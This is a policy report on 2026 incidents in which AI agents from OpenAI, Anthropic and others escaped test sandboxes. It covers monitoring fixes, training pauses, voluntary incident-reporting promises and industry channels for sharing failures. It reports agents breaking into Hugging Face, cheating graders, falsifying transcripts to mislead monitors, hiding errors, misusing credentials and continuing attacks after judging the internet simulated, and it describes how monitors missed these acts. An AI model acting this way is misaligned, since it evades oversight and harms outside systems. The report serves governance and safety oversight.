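| Live monitoring | Required for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | In place for its internal hacking tests and higher-risk training |
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | In development | Not described |
| Named owners for the response | Planned | Not described |
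| Right to halt work | Paged staff may end a run and should pause it after 30 minutes of doubt; wider rules planned | Not described |
| Automatic stop | Planned, for when paged staff do not answer | In place |
| Checks on suppliers | Not described | In place for outside hacking tests of unreleased models |
| Board-level review | A board committee oversees the work | Not described |

Anthropic's automatic stop is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on anyone answering a page. When the monitor detects an agent aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is building a weaker automatic stop that would end a test only after paged staff failed to respond. It is also developing a tool to halt every test of a given type at once, which would have helped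 on 19 July.

Anthropic based its checks on suppliers on what went wrong. Tests should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to break out first, under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact, which can turn out to be false, as happened in the Irregular tests. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to these practices, and it has resumed such tests. It does not say how it checks that testers comply.

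Board oversight is too slow to stop a test overnight, but a board committee could ask every quarter how often staff had used the 30-minute rule and what happened when they did. In its first announcement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The remedies also went to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders that advises management. OpenAI does not say what either body asked for or changed.

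### Evidence that the remedies work

So far the evidence comes mostly from running new monitors on old incidents. OpenAI calculates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting these particular behaviours, and the next escape may involve different ones.

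Anthropic's tests are more informative because one set of its monitors failed. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. Another set, which reads chains of thought after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its actions can repeat the agent's mistake. OpenAI's system also examines actions and the model's internal activity, which should help, though nobody outside the company has tested it.

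Agents can also tamper with what a monitor reads. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings may concern different records, but a company that depends on monitoring should establish whether agents can alter the logs its monitors read.

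The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and researchers, warns in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that badly calibrated monitors can miss critical failures or overwhelm the people who respond to their alerts, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the company's own monitoring overhead much lower, at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

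False alarms may prove to be the harder problem. METR reports that OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one agent in a thousand (an invented rate), a batch of 40,000 would produce 40 false alarms. Staff who have spent a week dismissing false alarms will be tempted to treat the next alert as their colleagues treated the one on 27 June. Neither company's August account gives the number of alerts since the changes, the share that were false or how long people took to respond. Those figures would be better evidence of whether the remedies work than another replay of the July events.

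### Speaking up

Monitors will not catch everything, and in late May people were the first to see that something was wrong. How people respond when they see a problem depends partly on what they think will happen to them.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, protects employees who raise warnings, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must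 also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

This protection suits a whistleblower who has discovered an impending disaster much better than it suits the team that saw a strange message board in May, when nobody had yet been harmed and the danger was hard to specify. The law's list of recipients also leaves out safety staff at other companies and independent evaluators such as METR, although other employment laws may protect some conversations with them.

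That omission is relevant to a dispute at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the two that had reviewed the Hugging Face remedies.

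OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked across companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details before sharing materials. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also fear that the dismissals, and what the company said about them, have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

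Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not explained what the three shared or which rule they broke. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can respond to a real breach of confidentiality in a way that frightens the rest of its staff. An OpenAI employee who notices something odd next spring won't know the details of this case, but will probably remember that people lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders about safety. That could most discourage the work of passing lessons from one developer to another. A clear written rule on what staff may tell evaluators and other developers would reduce that fear, whoever is right about October.

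### The training pauses

Both companies also paused some training. OpenAI stopped all work on the research model behind the break-in on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework.

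Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed most of this training by 31 August. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, describes this as a pause in the training of unreleased models, which sounds broader than Anthropic's account.

Neither company names the person or committee that decided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to the leadership, so presumably the leadership decided. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that several people who might have advised on the decision had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Toner thinks what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

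In 2026, developers' responses to warnings were mostly voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it would delay Astra. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but rolled that commitment back in February, five months before it needed a pause.

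## How well have voluntary promises to publish incident reports been kept, and why?

AI developers kept the promises they made in 2026 to publish accounts of particular incidents. OpenAI delivered its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in five weeks after promising it, though it made that promise only after the break-in. Anthropic published its first findings a week after it began investigating. None of the joint promises that developers have made to governments since 2023 requires a technical report when an agent escapes, so Meta and Google could publish far less about their own cases without breaking a promise.

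### What companies have promised

In July 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, does not contain the word "incident". Its closest promise is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum that the companies would join or set up. The companies also promised public reports, but only on major new models at release, which would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

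At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* describes these as policies on how a developer will assess risks and at what thresholds it will act to reduce them. They are plans for preventing accidents and don't commit anyone to publishing an account of one afterwards. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) begins its account of progress on these promises with a framework the company had published five months before the summit.

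On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. After two months of disclosures about escaped agents, the signatories agreed that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of these. The findings go to the company's own board, not to rivals or the public.

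*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies added dates to their commitments in early December. They agreed to form the safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to aim for a first board review by the end of January. None of the dates concerns incident reports, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House did not announce any means of enforcement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

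The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, deals with incidents most directly. In the text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents". They also include "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover near misses, such as an escape that a firewall blocked. But they don't promise to do any of this, and on a permanent channel they go only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format.

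The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the declaration, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, so two of the four developers that Irregular linked to its faulty tests have not joined the only declaration that mentions sharing incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement.

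None of the four promises requires a company to publish a technical incident report, sets a deadline for one or includes a penalty for not producing one. They differ mainly in who would receive any information the company shares.

| Promise | Nearest thing to incident reporting | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Sharing information about risks | A forum of companies, in contact with governments |
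| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publishing a safety framework | The public |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Audits of internal controls | A committee of the company's own board |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Sharing timely information on serious incidents | Governments and other developers, with no named contact |

### The record before the break-ins

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades developers on their safety practices. In 2025 it looked for each company's framework for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, it listed national rules on reporting unlawful content to the authorities, which have little to do with escaped agents.

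These entries cover only what companies had made public, so a company may have had a policy it did not publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. Yet in August 2026 it was still developing severity levels for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Both accounts may be true, since the example OpenAI gave in 2025 was a different kind of incident, in which it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. But a company's description of its own procedures is weak evidence of how they will work in an unfamiliar emergency.

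By then OpenAI and Anthropic had published many reports on misuse. The institute lists eight from OpenAI on malicious users between February 2024 and October 2025, and two from Anthropic in 2025. Those reports describe customers or outside attackers whom the developer caught. In an incident report, the developer has to explain what its own model did and what its staff missed, which is probably part of the reason developers have published fewer of them.

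The institute's next index came out in July 2026, shortly before OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mainly on public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta came fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Five companies also answered a survey, but the three that failed did not, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. Several of the reviewers were researchers with strong views on the dangers of AI.

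The index's findings about promises are more useful here than its grades, which cover far more than incident reporting and came too early to reflect how anyone handled the summer's break-ins. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". A developer can do the same with a promise to publish incident reports, and if it rewrites the promise before an incident, nobody can accuse it of breaking the old one.

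### Who published a report in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI promised "a technical report of our learnings in the coming weeks", and it published the report 36 days later, on 26 August. On 28 July it had already named the software product whose flaw let its agents escape and confirmed that it had told the maker, so other companies using the product knew which software to check about a month before the full report.

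The full report explains causes as well as events. For example, the impossible tasks that led agents to look for other routes in May were unintended. In its summary of the July break-in, OpenAI says that 93% of the test tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had got it. A rival can use these findings without knowing anything about OpenAI's network. It can remove impossible tasks from its tests, or give agents an acceptable way to give up.

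The report is less informative about how people made decisions, because OpenAI limited it to technical lessons. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but set no date for publishing that review. A month later The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the break-in and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Duball, who summarises the story, adds that the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. If that is right, the report left out a cause that other developers under the same pressure to launch would want to know about.

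In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents at once, without an outside victim forcing it to, and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation, among other things (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). This is far more than in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute recorded a blank entry for OpenAI. OpenAI's standing policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, now also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders.

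Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after it found them, while OpenAI took five weeks over a fuller report. On 31 August Anthropic promised to share more from a deeper analysis "in the coming weeks". It did so in September, when it also corrected errors in its first account of the models' behaviour. Publishing early and adding detail later was probably better for other developers, since they could check their network connections in July without waiting for the rest.

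Meta's public account is not a technical incident report, because such a report has to give the date of the event, and Meta has confirmed neither the date nor which model was involved. Google does not seem to have published anything about its Irregular case. In the Kimi K3 case, the tester, Frontier Security, gave the public account, and Moonshot does not seem to have added its own report. Frontier Security was better placed to write one because it held the logs.

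xAI does not appear in any of the break-ins that came out between July and October. Its agents may have behaved well, or xAI may not have searched its records as Anthropic did. Nobody outside the company can tell which.

| Developer | Incident | Own public report | Time taken | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in | Full technical report | 36 days after promising it | Timeline, technical causes, planned changes; little on who decided what |
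| OpenAI | Break-in during an Irregular test | Short account | 6 days after Irregular told it | Cause and outline |
| OpenAI | Six cases in training and evaluation | Reports under its new framework | Not known | Separate description of each case |
| Anthropic | Three break-ins during Irregular tests | Detailed report, expanded in September | 6 days after finding them | Course of each incident; conflicting accounts of the network fault |
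| Anthropic | January break-in | Detailed report | Weeks after finding it | Course of the incident and analysis of the model's reasoning |
| Anthropic | False police tip | Public account | 83 days after the event | What the model did and what its instructions left out |
| Meta | Break-in during an Irregular test | Brief statement | Not known | No date; model not confirmed |
| Google | Irregular test | None known | – | – |
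| Moonshot | Kimi K3 escape | None known; the tester disclosed it | – | – |

None of these rows shows a broken promise to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic made specific promises and kept them, although "in the coming weeks" is vague enough that either could have taken much longer without breaking its promise. Meta and Google had not promised such a report. When they signed the September accord, weeks after the Irregular cases came out, they accepted auditors and board reviews but no duty to tell anyone else what had happened. The clearest shortfalls are in other promises, such as those on pausing.

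### Why a company keeps quiet

Lawyers have good reason to advise developers against disclosure. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the technical report came out. OpenAI also faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, the plaintiffs accuse it of breaking the state's computer crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic, while preparing to go public, warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

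OpenAI's candour alone does not explain the lawsuits. Its agents had broken into another company, which announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and the attorneys general would soon have got involved even if OpenAI had said nothing. But a detailed report does make a plaintiff's job easier. OpenAI's report includes the advice that staff gave in June to let the test continue, which is among the most useful passages for another developer's on-call staff and probably also for a lawyer suing OpenAI.

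Competition also discourages disclosure. To explain why its agents misbehaved, OpenAI had to reveal that it was training a highly capable model it had never announced, and that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Customers and recruits can read this too. Some of the information also belongs to others. OpenAI's agents used accounts at other services, one of which the company did not name. A developer writing about a supplier's test may have to agree with the supplier on what to publish, and Anthropic and Irregular describe their shared fault differently.

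Publishing a report can also help attackers. If it explains how an agent got through a piece of software, it shows them how to do the same to anyone who has not yet fixed it. This justifies withholding the method until the software's maker has issued a fix, but not withholding the rest of the report, since advice such as "check whether your test network can reach the internet" does not help an attacker.

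The wording of the promises makes it easy for companies to comply while doing little. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, found in 2024 that most companies were technically meeting most of the White House commitments, but often weakly. For example, they had promised to reward people who reported flaws, but OpenAI's programme excluded flaws in its models, and Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes excluded tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that even a programme with such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". By that standard, a two-sentence press statement would satisfy the Paris Call.

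Public questionnaires can have the same weakness. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a voluntary scheme in which companies describe their own practices, includes a question on whether a company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. One company answered "yes", which does not show which reports it read or whether it changed anything afterwards.

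Candid companies also attract more scrutiny. OpenAI's first voluntary batch of reports led to a Fortune headline about agents "going rogue", and members of Congress wrote to Anthropic and Meta after the companies disclosed their incidents. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, will find more incidents than one that searches none, so ranking developers by their number of known incidents will put the most careful searchers near the bottom.

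### A worked example

Alder, the hypothetical developer whose ticket-buying agent got out through a faulty gateway, has five rivals that use the same gateway. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a full report would cost Alder 10, counting lawsuits, lost customers and staff time, and would save each rival 4 by sparing it the same accident. The rivals would save 20 in total, so the six companies together would be 10 better off. But Alder would bear the whole cost and get none of the savings, so if it considers only its own finances, it won't publish the report.

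The table gives Alder's expected gain or loss under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Alder publishes | Alder keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 |
| Reciprocity: each rival publishes a similar report, but only if Alder does | +10 | 0 |
| Safe harbour that removes 7 of the cost | −3 | 0 |
| Fine of 60 for concealment, with a 20% chance of discovery | −10 | −12 |
| Safe harbour, plus a fine of 20 with a 20% chance of discovery | −3 | −4 |

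Reciprocity works because Alder loses 10 by publishing its own report but gains 4 from each of its five rivals' reports. At least three rivals have to take part, since two would bring it only 8. It matters that Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call because a disclosure pact can lose its value for its members if too many companies stay out.

Alder would get 20 instead of 10 if it read everyone else's reports and hid its own. But if the others noticed and stopped publishing, it would lose 10 in every later round. Publishing is therefore the better choice if Alder expects at least one more round on average. If the others have only a one-in-four chance of noticing each time it hides something, Alder has to expect at least four more rounds. Developers that think the race will be over in two years may not expect that many.

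When incident reports are public, a company that breaks its promise to publish them is hard to punish, because it can still read everyone else's. The companies that keep the promise cannot withhold their reports from it without also withholding them from one another, whereas the members of a private channel can expel a company that doesn't contribute.

A safe harbour protects reporting companies from some penalties, or stops others from using their reports against them. In the example, it cuts Alder's loss from reporting from 10 to 3. Alder still loses by reporting, so a safe harbour alone doesn't change its decision. Combined with reciprocity, it helps a lot, because a single rival's report, worth 4 to Alder, then outweighs the loss.

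If concealment is hard to detect, the fine for it has to be large. With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine must be 50 just to match the cost of publishing. A safe harbour lowers the required fine to 15. But if the law punishes companies for hiding incidents they know about, some will avoid looking for them. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went looking, so a penalty for concealment works better alongside a duty to search.

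The example covers only the developers. The companies whose systems the agents enter also benefit from a report, which strengthens the case for publishing. But a report can also help attackers. If Alder's report helped them do 15 worth of damage to people who had not yet repaired their gateways, the total cost would be 25, more than the savings of 20, and Alder should withhold the dangerous details until the repair is available.

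The simplest version of the example also predicts that nobody would have published in 2026, but several developers did. One reason is that their incidents might have come out anyway. Hugging Face would probably have traced its break-in to OpenAI. Irregular knew about break-ins by several of its customers' models, and after Anthropic published on 30 July, its other customers could expect questions. If Alder thinks its secret has an 80% chance of coming out, and it would lose 15 if that happened, then it loses 12 on average by keeping quiet, which is more than it would lose by publishing. OpenAI's account of its Irregular case and Meta's statement both came out within a week of Anthropic's report, which fits this explanation.

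By the same reasoning, developers would not disclose incidents that no outsider knows about. OpenAI's six September cases are evidence against this, because OpenAI disclosed them even though they involved unreleased models in training and evaluation, where outsiders had little chance of noticing them. But at least one state was already investigating OpenAI, so the company may have expected some of its records to come out anyway.

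### The case for leaving it to the companies

Voluntary disclosure has had one large success. In the summer of 2026, two competing companies published detailed accounts of their own failures without a clear legal duty, and OpenAI's first announcement led to Anthropic's report within nine days. Few regulators could have drafted a reporting form that quickly, and a form drafted before July would probably not have covered agents that leave one another messages.

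A company that chooses what to publish can also report incidents that fall outside any legal definition. Laws need thresholds, usually based on harm, and OpenAI's September batch included behaviour, such as hiding errors, that might never have met a legal threshold. This is an advantage if developers can learn the same lessons from near misses as from disasters. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary commitments were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. OpenAI's disclosure framework could serve as a prototype for incident reporting rules.

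In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Londono (2026) calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation. Londono acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories treated the accord as provisional. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters "this is a start", and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

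This case is good for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it rests only on incidents that somebody disclosed. A developer that found a break-in and concealed it would not appear in any scorecard, and Google's case is public only because a supplier mentioned it. The two best reports also came from companies under unusual pressure. One company's victim had already gone public, and the other's rival had just admitted to an incident of its own. A developer will feel much less pressure to report an incident that nobody else knows about when no rival has recently disclosed one.

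OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, called for harmonised rules on the transparency and accountability of frontier developers, rather than relying on voluntary promises alone. It cited the company's own break-in as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. OpenAI may be acting out of public spirit, but such rules would also serve its interests. A company that already bears the cost of publishing gains if its rivals have to bear it too, and one common set of rules is cheaper to follow than several.

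Others would rely more on the courts. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent break-ins, which matters more than reporting them well. But it also increases the risk of being candid, which is most of Alder's 10, so more liability without some protection for reports could make developers more careful but less informative. The signatories of the September accord can test the voluntary approach without waiting for legislators. They have agreed to announce roadmaps for their technical safety controls by 31 December, and any roadmap could include a promise to publish a technical report within a fixed number of days of finding an incident.

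## Can developers share failures privately with one another?

Six developers have had a private channel for sharing safety findings since March 2025, but there is no public evidence that they used it to share any warning about the 2026 break-ins. As written, its scope is better suited to reporting dangerous models than badly configured tests. In August 2026, a much larger alliance drafted a proposal for a second channel that would be well suited to reporting these failures. A month later, the channel was still a proposal, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance.

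### What the six members agreed to share

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, all signed the voluntary agreement. They spent about a year working out its scope with their own experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information that members can share:

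- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is attacking and how.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, and acting autonomously.

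The agreement also allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and finding security gaps in a company's own systems.

These limits matter because the members are competitors. A company that describes a failure may give away technical secrets, and competition authorities are wary of rivals who discuss their products in private. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but its brief does not explain how they work. The limits on use may be hard to enforce. If OpenAI told Google which training tasks had taught OpenAI's agents to look for ways around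 restrictions, Google could remove similar tasks from its own training. But Google's engineers would also have learned something about making agents persistent, and they couldn't forget it when they worked on their own agents.

### Does the agreement cover an escaped agent?

The agreement covers what an escape reveals about a model much better than it covers the mistakes that let the model out. The table compares some of the 2026 failures with the published categories.

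| What went wrong | Closest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents used an unknown software flaw to leave their sandbox | Capabilities of concern | Good, since the Forum lists both hacking and autonomy |
| OpenAI's agents left one another messages and worked together | Capabilities of concern | Fairly good, as a form of autonomy |
| Claude Mythos 5 decided that the real internet was fake and kept attacking | Vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Arguable, as a weakness in the model |
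| Irregular's test environment had an open internet connection | Vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Poor, since the flaw was in the network and not in the model |
| On-call staff let a test continue after an alert | None | None |

The "threats" category covers attacks by people on models, so it doesn't fit the 2026 cases, in which models carried out the attacks.

A lawyer could argue, on a generous reading, that a badly configured test compromises the safety of the model inside it. The list of permitted uses would support this reading, because it allows a company that hears about an open connection to improve its evaluations and look for gaps in its own systems. But the agreement doesn't clearly cover another member sending that warning. The Forum could fix this by adding a fourth category for failures of testing and containment.

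The Forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels rather than in mandatory reports. That would make its own channel an obvious place for them, but none of the channel's three categories mentions them.

### What the first year achieved

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could serve a good or a bad purpose. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

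Outsiders can confirm that the agreement exists and roughly what it covers, but not much else. In these updates, the Forum does not say how many warnings were sent, who sent them, how quickly they arrived or what any company changed as a result. Its examples mostly concern people misusing models, not agents leaving their test environments.

The most specific public example also concerns outsiders. *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article that relays a Bloomberg story, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that were copying their models by training on the models' answers. The account is second-hand, so the details may be unreliable. If it is right, three competitors can cooperate quickly when outsiders are harming all of them, but admitting that their own agents have broken into somebody else's computers is harder.

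There is no public sign that developers used this channel to warn one another in the summer of 2026. All four developers that Irregular linked to its faulty tests are Forum members, so they already had a way to do so. But Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's public announcement, and OpenAI learned about its own second break-in from Irregular. Neither company mentions a warning through the Forum in its account.

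The channel is confidential, so a warning could have gone through it without becoming public. The Hugging Face break-in is also a poor test of the channel, because OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible only two days after finding out. A fairer test is whether OpenAI shared what its staff saw in May and June, when agents were getting onto the internet and moving through the company's network. Some of OpenAI's own leaders did not know about the agents' message board in early July, so Google's leaders probably did not either.

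### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies that Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026, proposed its own channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), eight days later. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source software projects, lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). One of these companies was a victim of the summer's largest break-in.

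SAFE defines what members should share by type of event, whereas the Forum defines it by type of knowledge. Under the SAFE draft, members would report when an AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it lacks permission. They would also report certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that believing the environment was simulated is no excuse for not reporting. These rules would clearly cover the Irregular cases, but it is less certain that they would cover the false police tip, because anyone may fill in a public form.

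In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says the usual system for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit agents, because there is often no patch to issue when a model uses access it should not have had. He expects the most useful reports to be ones nobody publishes at present, about near misses in which an agent probes a boundary and fails to get past it.

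Members would have to keep the evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool calls, logs, network settings, model and safeguard versions, credentials, human approvals and a full timeline. Reviewers would also ask whether a cloud company or an outside tester had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on. Anthropic and Irregular still disagree about whether this happened with the open connection. A reviewer with both companies' settings and approval records could probably settle the disagreement.

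Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. The table compares the draft's other deadlines with what Anthropic did about the three incidents it had found by 24 July, assuming that each deadline runs from when a company finds an incident.

| Step | SAFE's draft deadline | Date for Anthropic | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
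| Tell the affected organisations | As soon as possible | – | Notified them on 27 July |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days | 30 July | Published its findings on 30 July |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | 23 August | Published on 30 July |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 22 October | Described its changes on 31 August |

Anthropic would have met all of the scheme's deadlines, although the scheme did not yet exist. The deadlines would make more difference to a company like Meta, which has never published the date of its break-in. Even so, a member could delay publication for a long time, because the 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints" and a company could cite a pending lawsuit as a legal constraint.

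Four business days is also too slow when the danger is ongoing. The UK AI Security Institute began its risky test of Mythos 5 on Saturday 25 July and stopped it on Tuesday 28 July, two days before Anthropic's report to SAFE would have been due. The duty to notify "affected organisations" might not have helped either, because the institute was not a victim. The draft would be better if it separately required developers to immediately warn anyone else testing the same model.

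SAFE could have helped more with the earlier warnings. If OpenAI had reported its agents' forbidden internet access within four business days of 26 May, other members could have known seven weeks before the Hugging Face announcement. But this assumes that OpenAI belonged to SAFE, that the draft's near-miss rule covered the event, and that the team who saw it told someone who knew the rule.

### Who has joined

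SAFE does not seem to have started work. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed the draft as a current request for comments in September, and nobody appears to have announced a final version since.

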